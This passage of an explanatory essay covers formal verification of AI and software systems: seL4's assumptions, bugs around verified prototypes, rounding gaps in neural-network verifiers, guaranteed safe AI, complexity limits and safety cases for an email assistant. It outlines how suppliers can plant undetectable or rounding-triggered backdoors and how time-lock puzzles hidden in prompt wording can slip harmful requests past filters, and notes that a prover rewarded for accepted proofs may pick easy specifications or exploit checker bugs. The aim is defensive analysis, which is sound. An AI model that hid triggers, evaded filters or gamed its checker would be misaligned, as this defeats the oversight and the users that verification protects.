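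Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, explain why no attack of this kind can refute a proof. A proof is a deduction about a model, whereas the claim that a real computer is secure is about the world, and only observation can support or undermine it. They compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which few customers read. In February 2018 they found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 together with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project explains in its own FAQ that the proofs do not guarantee this.

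When a proof rests on a false assumption, researchers can sometimes change the system and then try to prove the assumption. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes work at UNSW Sydney on a proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks. The kernel would have to clear all the traces one program leaves in the processor core before the next program runs, and earlier research found that common processors lack the instructions for this. The UNSW group and ETH Zürich now have an experimental processor that provides them. The proof is unfinished and will depend on a new assumption, that the processor clears what it is supposed to.

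#### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

The ordinary code around a proof is a more common source of trouble than hardware. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research prototypes that store data on several servers and keep the copies consistent. All three had machine-checked proofs. Eleven of the bugs were in unproved code that connected the proved part to the network, the disk and the users, or in libraries and software that this code relied on. Three were in the tools that ran the proofs, and two were in the specifications.

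One of the systems, Chapar, used algorithms that are correct if the network is reliable, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived a second time, it could overwrite a newer one, and a user might then see the reply to a message but not the message itself.

A more alarming bug affected the tools used to verify another system, IronFleet. The theorem prover had crashed because its package mixed incompatible files. The program that read its results stopped before reaching the error message and reported that everything had passed. In this state, it would have approved any program, even one that contained a contradiction. The fix was to change the order in which it checked for the success and error messages.

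The proofs were still useful. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the proved protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. Mature systems without proofs had many protocol mistakes. The remaining bugs were concentrated in components of typically a few hundred lines each, so testers knew where to look, and the researchers' testing kit could detect 13 of the 16. Fonseca and colleagues warn that three systems are a small sample, but the pattern fits the email assistant too. If a developer proves that CaMeL's interpreter handles untrusted data correctly, the code that connects it to the mail server deserves the most testing.

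### When the computer rounds differently

Neural networks add and multiply very many numbers, and computers round the results. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216, because there is no room for the last digit. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. In the more precise 64-bit format, both orders give 1. The result depends on the format and on the order of the steps, and the order can change with the hardware, the software library and even the number of images processed at once.

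Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that computes without rounding. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs to an existing network that violated a complete verifier's robustness claims. They attributed this to verifiers modelling rounding inaccurately.

Many later verifiers account for their own rounding errors, so their bounds always contain the exact result. But the hospital's computer produces a rounded result, which may lie outside those bounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier practically sound only if it covers every output the deployed network can produce, and they know of no verifier that achieves this in general.

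To demonstrate the problem, they took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added hidden parts that react to how the computer calculates. One altered version classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic, but only 0.11% of the same digits in 32-bit arithmetic. Another got 98.11% of them right when a graphics processor handled ten digits at a time, and 0.11% when it handled one at a time.

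The researchers then gave the altered networks to eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, from the same family as the winner of the 2026 competition. All eight detected the easiest version, in which the behaviour depended on the order of calculation, but missed the hardest version of that kind. They also all missed a version triggered by a different number format from the one the verifier used. The hardest version never misbehaved in the eight environments the researchers tried. The researchers argue that a verifier should detect it anyway, because nobody can list every order of calculation that a complex system might use.

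This threat comes mainly from whoever supplies the network, because the hidden behaviour has to be built in deliberately. A hospital that buys from a vendor it trusts has less to fear. Rounding errors in an honestly trained network are usually tiny, and matter only when the margin between "tumour" and "no tumour" is almost zero. A vendor can allow for these errors by proving a slightly larger margin than it needs. The risk is greater when the vendor builds on somebody else's pre-trained network, because a certificate computed on the vendor's machines may not hold on the hospital's.

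Szász and colleagues do not offer a complete fix, but they note that interval bounds would be sound in practice if the deployed system always calculated in the same order and the verifier used exactly that order, number format and rounding rules. The vendor would then have to keep the hardware and software fixed as part of the guarantee, and an update to the graphics processor could invalidate it.

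Rounding is one of several ways the model and the program can differ. Developers usually export a trained network to a standard file format before verifying it, and may convert it again for use, so the verifier and the hospital can end up with different versions. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses this by using a single definition of the network, written in the proof language Lean, for both running and verifying it. Another approach is to verify the network's program code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that earlier attempts had mixed results, and provides 912 pieces of code, from single functions to whole networks, for testing the tools.

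### Valid certificates for wrong answers

A robustness certificate covers only images close to the one the classifier received, so a large certified distance doesn't show that the answer is right and can be badly misleading. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) demonstrated this with altered images that looked natural and received strong certificates, even though certified classifiers labelled them wrongly.

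The certificates were valid. The attack changed each image by more than the certified distance, in ways that people hardly notice, and moved it into a region where the classifier gives the same wrong answer for every nearby image. Distance is a poor measure of what people notice. A 1% change to every pixel of a scan would be hard to see, but it is far outside the radius in the earlier smoothing example. The certificate for the altered scan is valid, but it gives no information about the original.

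This limits what a hospital gains by certifying each incoming scan. An insider who skilfully alters a scan by more than the certified distance may get a certified "no tumour", which looks more trustworthy than an uncertified one. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the general point that certificates cannot be used to tell clean images from adversarial ones, because both can be certified.

The same paper found that certificates can also help attackers. No successful change exists within the certified distance, so an attacker who knows that distance can skip the region and search further out. An attack that used this information found the smallest successful changes 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the typical size of a change by more than 10%. A hospital should therefore consider carefully whether to show the certified distance to everyone who can submit a scan.

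The proof doesn't need fixing, but the vendor has to word the claim correctly, and the hospital needs a separate way, such as a digital signature, to verify that the scan is the one the scanner made.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from single properties to the effects of AI systems on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their argument has three premises:

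1. People can build a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. They can write a safety specification, which states in the same mathematical terms which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier can show that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is accurate, and produce a proof that others can check.

If all three hold, nobody needs to understand the AI system's inner workings or trust the company that built it. For the email assistant, the world model would describe mailboxes, permissions and every outside connection. The specification would prohibit confidential text from reaching anyone not allowed to read it. The verifier would check each planned action, or the program that controls the actions, and block whatever it could not prove safe.

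The logic is sound, but each premise can be false in a way that resembles one of the failures above. A world model can leave out a connection, as the model of seL4's hardware left out timing. A specification can omit a necessary property, as the Wi-Fi standard did. A verifier can check an idealised network that calculates differently from the real one.

#### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

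Andrew Dickson disputes the first premise in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Software follows exact rules that its makers wrote, but we have no such exact description of the physical world. Models of cells, bodies or societies are rough approximations, and even a good model needs detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which are often impossible to take. Dickson concludes that strong guarantees about what AI systems will do in the physical world are impossible, and that people could at best prove things about approximations of it.

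seL4's developers, who have more experience with such proofs than almost anyone, accept part of this. They write that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that other methods have to validate them. They don't regard this as a reason to give up proofs, since it is easier to check a short list of assumptions than thousands of lines of code.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI similarly reply that a world model does not have to be exact if it includes its own uncertainty. For example, an insulin pump's model can allow for a wide range of patient reactions instead of predicting a particular patient's, and the verifier can then prove that the dose stays safe across that range. The guarantee can also be probabilistic or cover only some parts of a system.

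This reply works well when a simple limit prevents the harm, such as a maximum dose. It works less well when the harm depends on what people do with an answer, because nobody can write down a range that covers every way advice might mislead. Probabilities raise a further problem, because an attacker can deliberately cause a case that is unlikely under the model.

#### How far has this got?

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple set up. The programme aims to develop tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, and to test them in areas such as energy.

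*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities after a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Supporters of the approach were involved. Dalrymple contributed, and three co-authors of the 2024 proposal, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, sat on the planning committee. The paper found that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, will behave. It expresses hope that further research will change this, and describes accurate world models as still challenging to build.

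The document lists two ways to avoid proving things about a large neural network directly. One is to have an AI system turn part of what it has learned into ordinary program code, and then verify the code. Song and colleagues give the example of a physicist who can write down how to steer a rocket but not how they recognise their mother. The chest-scan classifier's task is closer to recognising one's mother, since nobody has managed to write rules for what a faint tumour looks like.

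The other route is to build systems from small verified components, starting with the hardware. The danger is that secure components can form an insecure system, as two did in KRACK. The interactions between components therefore need proofs too, and those take time. According to Sison, 17 years after the first seL4 proof, nobody has fully proved that the kernel's specification provides the guarantees in its reference manual to the programs running on it. In 2026, the group had almost finished the proofs for a few motivating cases.

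A more modest goal is to prove that a system cannot take certain dangerous actions, such as sending data out without permission. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked this as the ninth most important priority for AI security. Such a proof needs only an accurate description of the software and its connections, not a model of biology or society. The rules built into CaMeL and CaMeLoT are early examples of this approach.

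### What AI-written proofs changed

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was a major obstacle to verifying systems. In 2026 AI systems settled mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades, and wrote long proofs in languages such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. Anyone who receives such a proof has to trust the checker and understand what the theorem states, but does not have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof.

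Automating proofs helps with some of the gaps more than others. If an AI system can do the work, developers can verify start-up code, connecting code and the rounded arithmetic the program actually uses, instead of relying on assumptions about them. They can also repeat the proof after every update. But more proofs would not reveal that a list of permitted actions should have included image loading.

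People also still need time to understand a specification. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it. A hospital's buyer doesn't have that much time or the training. If AI systems produce hundreds of theorems about a product, the buyer may understand their combined guarantee less well than a single claim in plain English.

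Automation can make a weak specification harder to notice. One test in Chapar was supposed to check whether a photo had arrived before the post announcing it. By mistake it checked for the post, whose arrival the program had already established, so the test always passed. An AI system that writes the program, the specification and the proof could make such a mistake in all three, and the checker would accept the result. A system rewarded in training for accepted proofs may also settle on specifications that are easy to satisfy, or find a bug in the checker like the one in IronFleet's tools. It is therefore important to keep the checker small. seL4's main proofs use a tool designed to minimize the trusted code, and a separate program can recheck them.

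Developers can test a specification by breaking the program on purpose. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not cover what they broke. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that its servers no longer recognised duplicate requests, and the altered version passed every check. If the request had been a payment, a customer might have paid twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the promised property differently from Fonseca's group. They added a comment to the code to make the limit clear.

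The researchers' tool found such changes by trial and error, rerunning the proof for each attempt. It needed between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average, depending on the function. Automatic proofs that take little computing make this kind of test practical for ordinary companies. The email assistant's developer could delete the approval step, or add a new way for data to leave, and see whether the proof fails as it should.

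A developer can also test the specification against known attacks by describing EchoLeak in the model and checking whether the specification forbids it, much as researchers did with KRACK and the Wi-Fi standard. This finds omissions that known attacks exploit, but a new attack may depend on one that nobody has thought of. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who did not write the specification write its tests, since those who wrote it are likely to overlook the same thing twice. AI systems can help by proposing attacks and pointing out cases that the rules do not mention. Somebody still has to decide whether the assistant may load an image from an unknown website, and an owner who wants newsletters to display properly may decide that it can.

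## Are there limits that no method can remove?

Engineers can close many gaps between a proof and a real system one at a time, by modelling another channel or verifying another piece of code. But mathematicians have proved that some guarantees are impossible, or take impractically long to check, whatever the method. How much these results matter for a chest-scan classifier or an email assistant depends on what each theorem assumes.

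### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, such as never sending a confidential file. The proof applies to any non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others do not.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that no procedure can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program ever sends a confidential file. To learn whether a program P stops, they could write a new program that runs P with its access to mail switched off and then sends a confidential file. The new program sends the file exactly when P stops, so the checker would also settle Turing's question, which is impossible.

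Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure that must give a correct answer for every program. It doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, or a checker that sometimes answers "not proved". It also assumes that programs can run forever and use unlimited memory, whereas a chest-scan classifier performs a fixed number of steps and stops. If the classifier contains 1,000 ReLUs, the units that replace negative numbers with zero, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Within each combination the network is a linear function, which standard software can check. A complete verifier can therefore always determine whether small pixel changes alter the answer, although it might need longer than the age of the universe.

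Agents come closer to meeting Rice's assumptions, because they can run in a loop and store notes. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), even a network with four units per layer can carry out any computation if it repeatedly receives its own output as input. A developer can avoid the problem by limiting the number of repetitions, because the loop then amounts to an ordinary deep network, which is hard but possible to verify.

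### How hard is it to verify a network?

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size (polynomial time). The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution fast. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

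*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced a verifier for aircraft collision-avoidance networks and argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verifying here means determining whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) agreed with the result but found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof.

One half of the proof must show that a computer can check a proposed counterexample fast. Running the network on it may not be enough, because the numbers in the counterexample might have too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active, which leaves a linear problem that a computer can solve fast. Their argument also implies that if a counterexample exists, there is one of manageable length.

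The other half translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether all of them can hold at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute this condition as

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

The result for each condition is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds these results. A verifier that can tell whether the total can reach the number of conditions can also solve 3-SAT. But the network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. One remedy is to require that ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) equals 0.5 for every input x, which holds only if x is 0 or 1.

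The problem remains hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange proved that it is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* contains a similar proof for deep networks with only four units per layer.

NP-completeness describes the worst case as networks grow, so verifiers can still settle most practical problems, as the winner of the 2026 competition did. A counterexample to robustness is always short enough to check quickly, but if NP ≠ coNP, as is widely believed, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness in any format.

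An attacker can also make the worst case common, for example by sending the hospital many scans altered to make the verifier run out of time.

### What the refuted hypothesis changes

NP-completeness does not settle how slow a verifier must be. For finer estimates, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) of 1999, which states that for some fixed ε > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that ETH is false. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that the new algorithms are still slower than polynomial time, so P ≠ NP remains open.

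In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) used ETH to estimate how much computation verification requires. A simple verifier can check every region in which a network is linear. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and up to n units in each hidden layer has up to about n^((ℓ−1)d) such regions. If ETH were true, no method could be substantially faster. That conclusion no longer has support, but most of the paper's results never depended on ETH.

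| Claim about verifying ReLU networks | What it assumes | Status after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is NP-complete | Nothing | Unchanged |
| No method is fast for all networks | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| Even with two layers, the power of the network's size in the running time must grow with the number of inputs | FPT ≠ W[1], a counterpart of P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| Going through all regions is close to the best possible method | ETH | Support lost |

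The last claim may still hold under a different assumption. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a proposed hypothesis about finding a clique, a group of mutually connected points in a network. The new algorithms do not refute it. Froese and colleagues' proof starts from a version of the clique problem, so their bound should hold if that hypothesis is true. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, use a weaker hypothesis from 1990 to recover many other results that relied on ETH, with slightly smaller exponents.

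OpenAI's and Anthropic's new 3-SAT algorithms will not make existing verifiers any faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that attains the proved bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions in a 3-SAT problem). Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older ones at about 2^33,858 clauses, and lowered this to 2^420 for problems with as many clauses as variables. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so no real input could be this large.

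### Backdoors that nobody can find

Other limits hold only if cryptography is secure. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) describes how a dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. For example, a supplier could modify a chest-scan classifier to check faint details of each scan for a valid signature, give the supplier's chosen answer if there is one, and work normally otherwise. A hospital that can only submit scans and read the answers would have to forge a signature to discover the backdoor.

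This method works for any model, but someone who can read the program might notice the signature check. The paper also gives a stronger construction for certain training methods that use randomly chosen features. The supplier tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and the backdoor stays hidden even from a buyer who has the parameters and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their conclusion is broader than their proof, which covers only these training methods when the buyer can inspect the model.

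A hospital may be able to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote among a classifier's answers on noisy copies of a scan, works even if the classifier came from a dishonest supplier. No trigger smaller than the certified distance can change the result, though a larger one still could. A buyer with enough computing power can also choose the random numbers used in training and repeat the training.

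### Filters that cannot keep up

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved a limit on filters that screen prompts before a language model reads them. Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. Solving the classic version requires squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes, and nobody knows a shortcut that works without knowing the primes.

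An attacker can lock a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but a faster filter does not. The attacker then hides the puzzle in the wording of a prompt. A program that writes innocent prompts chooses among suitable words at random. The attacker uses the puzzle's digits to make these choices instead, so the result looks like any other innocent prompt. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the request.

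Ball and colleagues also proved that if the attacker and the model share a secret key, no filter that runs in polynomial time can detect the harmful prompts. Another of their theorems, on filtering a model's answers, applies even to filters with more computing time than the model, but only when harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe.

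The theorems show only that some models defeat every such filter. Ball and colleagues built a model for the proof and acknowledge that it "may exhibit contrived behavior", but they note that attackers have exploited contrived weaknesses before, as in the 2016 theft of over $60 million from an Ethereum contract. Their warning is reasonable, especially for a company that uses a model from a supplier it does not trust. But a model that has not been trained to look for hidden puzzles must be instructed to do so, and a filter can check for that instruction.

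The results also concern filters that judge text, so they do not affect a rule in code that checks only an email's recipient. The theorem about answers matters more for slanted advice, which such a rule cannot catch.

### Did the cryptography survive 2026?

AI systems found new attacks on cryptography in 2026, which raises the question of whether these theorems still hold. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, the basis of major encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two of these standards, but the attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the standards' security. One of the backdoor constructions for random features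 also relies on a lattice problem, but there is no public sign that the new attack breaks it.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had also found other weaknesses. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) notes that the companies did not name the affected algorithms, though they said the US post-quantum standards were not among them. It is therefore unclear whether time-lock puzzles based on large primes are still secure. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports no public record, as of that date, of anyone breaking encryption in practical use.

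Breaking one signature scheme would not refute the theorems, since they only require that some secure scheme exists. If every scheme failed, suppliers could no longer use signatures to hide backdoors, but safety would hardly improve, because a hospital could not use them to check that a scan is genuine.

### An argument from complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power could remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million repeated zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan treats an input, the system's output and the safety policy as one piece of data, x. The theorem is that, for every sufficiently large n, a given sound proof system cannot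 prove "x complies with the policy, and its complexity is above n" for any x.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A short program could then go through all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement, and print x. The program needs perhaps 10,000 bits for its fixed instructions and about 20 bits for n. It would therefore describe x in far fewer than a million bits, which the system had proved impossible.

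The theorem is correct, but it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. It rules out proving compliance and high complexity together, and the complexity may be the only part that cannot be proved. For example, if an insulin pump must never give more than ten units at once, anyone can verify that a dose of eight units complies, however complex the patient's blood sugar record is. The same applies to any policy that a program can always check. For policies that no program can always check, Rice's theorem and Gödel's work on unprovable statements already imply limits.

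Hasan proposes attaching a proof to each output as a remedy. This would not avoid the supposed limit, because the paper already defines verification as the existence of a proof in a fixed system. If a compliant output had no proof, there would be nothing to attach. The proposal has practical merits, but they do not depend on this theorem.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Image classifiers that have been hardened against attack usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable for some kinds of data. Suppose a medical scan contains one clear sign that correctly indicates whether there is a tumour 95% of the time, along with thousands of faint traces that are each nearly useless alone but together are almost always right. An attacker cannot change the clear sign, but can shift every trace slightly so that a tumour's traces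 look exactly like those of healthy tissue.

A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary scans has to follow the traces in at least four out of five cases where the clear sign is misleading. Under attack, a scan with a tumour looks just like a healthy scan with a misleading sign, so the classifier usually gets it wrong, and its accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the clear sign is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. No training method can produce a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary scans and 95% accurate under attack.

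Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that training methods, rather than this limit, explain the losses on real images. They measured the distances between pictures with different labels in standard collections. In CIFAR-10, any two pictures with different labels differed by at least 21% of the brightness range in some pixel, while attackers are usually allowed to change each pixel by only about 3%. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those pictures must therefore exist, for example one that copies the label of the nearest picture.

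The finding shows that such a classifier exists for the pictures measured, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new pictures. It also does not show that every slightly altered picture still looks like its original class, and the earlier experiment with people suggests that some do not.

For the chest-scan classifier, the conflict depends on how much the tumour brightens the scan. If a tumour brightens a few pixels by 1% of the range and an attacker may change any pixel by 1%, the attacker can erase the brightening. The scan is then identical to a healthy one, and no classifier can label both correctly. If the tumour is much brighter than the allowed changes, this argument does not apply, and better training may reduce the loss of accuracy.

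### Working within the limits

Restricting the kind of network can avoid the worst cases. Sälzer and Lange proved that verification is fast for networks with a fixed maximum number of ReLUs. Froese and colleagues studied networks whose output is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the input. For these, a computer can quickly calculate the most the output can change for a given total change to all pixels. If a tumour score is 0.3 above the threshold and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, no alteration smaller than 0.15 can push it below the threshold. However, a bowl-shaped function may be too simple for the task. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the known method is fast only for networks with few inputs, and scans have too many.

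Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, but a vendor needs only one network that works well and has a short proof of robustness. Certified training is one way to get such a network, though it reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. For agents, a developer can likewise forbid open-ended loops and check each plan before it runs, as CaMeLoT does.

A buyer can require the vendor to supply the proof. The vendor may spend weeks searching for it, while the buyer only has to check it. This works well for fixed properties of a product, but a certificate for a new scan can't be produced until the scan exists. If the classifier runs on the vendor's servers, a cryptographic proof of the kind Hasan mentions could show that the certified version produced the answer, but not that the answer was right.

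The remaining option is to accept a bounded risk. A hospital can give the verifier two minutes per scan and send unresolved cases to a radiologist. The theoretical limit then means extra work for radiologists, which the hospital can measure and plan for.

Rice's theorem matters mainly to anyone who advertises a tool that correctly classifies every possible agent as safe or unsafe. Hasan's theorem still allows a hospital or company to verify any particular policy that a program can check. NP-completeness and the accuracy trade-off affect everyday decisions about computing time, network size and how many mistakes to accept on ordinary scans. The results based on cryptography matter most when a company buys a model from someone it has reason to distrust, because inspecting the model or filtering its text may not reveal what the supplier has hidden.

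## How is the evidence put together into a claim that a system is safe enough?

A company that wants to deploy an email assistant may have a proof about the software around the model, a report from outside testers and an alarm for suspicious messages. None of these is enough on its own, and an attacker can exploit any weakness they leave uncovered. Engineers in other industries combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

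### What a safety case contains

A safety case divides a top claim about the system into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence, such as a test report, to support it directly. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) adds two parts to this structure. A side claim is an assumption that the smaller claims need to establish the larger one, for example that a list of dangers is complete. A defeater is a reason for doubt that either contradicts a claim or shows that the evidence for it is too weak.

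Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). An explicit argument became a requirement in the 1970s, and in the 1990s engineers began to organise that argument as claims supported by evidence. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after 167 people died on Piper Alpha in 1988, and for railways in 1994. Aviation and the car industry use them too. In a safety case, the operator argues that its own system is safe enough instead of following a fixed list of rules, so the method suits technology that does not yet have good rules.

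Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and has since published sketches and templates. One template is for arguing that a model cannot give attackers dangerous help with hacking.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases are mostly based on testers finding nothing dangerous in a finished model. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test planes didn't crash. The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, who understand the behavior of large models far less well than engineers understand jet engines. But it fits the email assistant well, because much of its protection is ordinary code that somebody designed.

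### A case for the email assistant

Suppose the company's top claim is "no confidential file leaves the company through this assistant, against an outsider who can send it email". This wording leaves out dishonest employees and stolen passwords. The company also has to decide what counts as a file leaving. If summaries don't count, the claim could be true even if the assistant emailed a competitor a summary of every contract.

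In this example, everything the assistant sends out must pass through a gate, which is ordinary code that blocks confidential text unless the recipient is allowed to read it. The software labels each file and applies the same label to any text the model produces from that file, much as FIDES does. The case has four parts.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Everything the assistant sends out passes through the gate | A list of all routes out, and an automatic check of the program's possible paths | The list may omit a route, such as the image loading in EchoLeak |
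| Tests | The gate stops confidential text in the running product | Outside testers attacked version 3.2 for two weeks and got nothing out | Testers with more time or a new idea might succeed |
| Monitoring | The assistant in daily use is still the one the company examined | Software compares version, permissions and settings every hour, and stops outgoing mail if anything differs | The supplier may change something that the comparison does not cover |
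| Side claim | If the other three claims are true, nothing confidential gets out | A review by someone who did not write the case | An employee may have labelled a confidential file as public |

The testers attacked version 3.2 because version 3.1 lost a planted document 12 times in the earlier example of a test report. Those 12 thefts refute the top claim for version 3.1, however good the rest of the evidence is.

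To judge how much a clean test is worth, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the same result would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe is

(P(e given c) − P(e given not c)) / (P(e given c) + P(e given not c)),

where e is the evidence and c the claim. Suppose a sound gate would survive any test. If a flawed gate would survive a fixed list of old attacks 90% of the time, a clean result on that list scores 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. If a flawed gate would survive two weeks of skilled, adaptive attack only 20% of the time, a clean result scores 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise rough grades such as "low" and "high". Even a rough answer would stop the company from relying on a test that almost any product would pass.

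### How confidence adds up

Suppose the company is 95% confident in each of the design, test and monitoring claims, and for the moment certain of the side claim. The top claim needs all three, and each could be false with a probability of 5%. The chance that at least one is false is no more than the sum of these doubts, so confidence in the top claim is at least

1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.85.

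A company that is 95% sure of each of three claims can be only 85% sure that all three are true in the worst case, where no two would ever be false together. If the doubts are independent, its confidence is 0.95³, or about 86%. If one hidden mistake would make all three claims false at once, it could be as high as 95%. A company that doesn't know how its doubts are related can rely on only the 85% figure, which drops to 80% if it is also just 95% sure of the side claim.

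Larger cases suffer more. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both calculations to a small part of the hacking template. To be 95% confident in the result, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of seven components. With lower figures chosen for illustration, including 60% for one claim, multiplying gave 20% and adding up the doubts gave zero. (They write that both methods assume independence, but only multiplying does.)

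Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. If the company added a second gate that could stop whatever the first one missed, and its 5% doubts about each gate were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. But an attacker will look for a message that gets past both, and if the doubts aren't independent, the chance of both failing could still be 5%.

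The input percentages are also subjective because, unlike the 95% in the rule of three, they only express how strongly somebody believes a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review of twelve proposals for calculating confidence in such arguments, all of which could produce implausible results. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily right. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes another approach, which is to report how many of the listed doubts have been resolved, such as "eight out of ten". This is easy to understand, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one.

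The arithmetic is more useful for deciding where to work next. If the company is 99% sure of the design but only 80% sure of the monitoring, another proof about the design can add at most one percentage point of confidence, while better monitoring could add up to 20.

Whether 85% is enough depends on what the assistant can read. Standards for car and aircraft software specify how much rigour each level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues note that no such standard exists for the most advanced AI models. A company might accept 85% for an assistant that handles meeting notes and reject it for one that handles merger plans. It could then gather more evidence, block the assistant's access to the merger plans, or make a weaker claim with more confidence, such as a limit on how many files are likely to leak in a year.

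### What an update or a new attack does to the case

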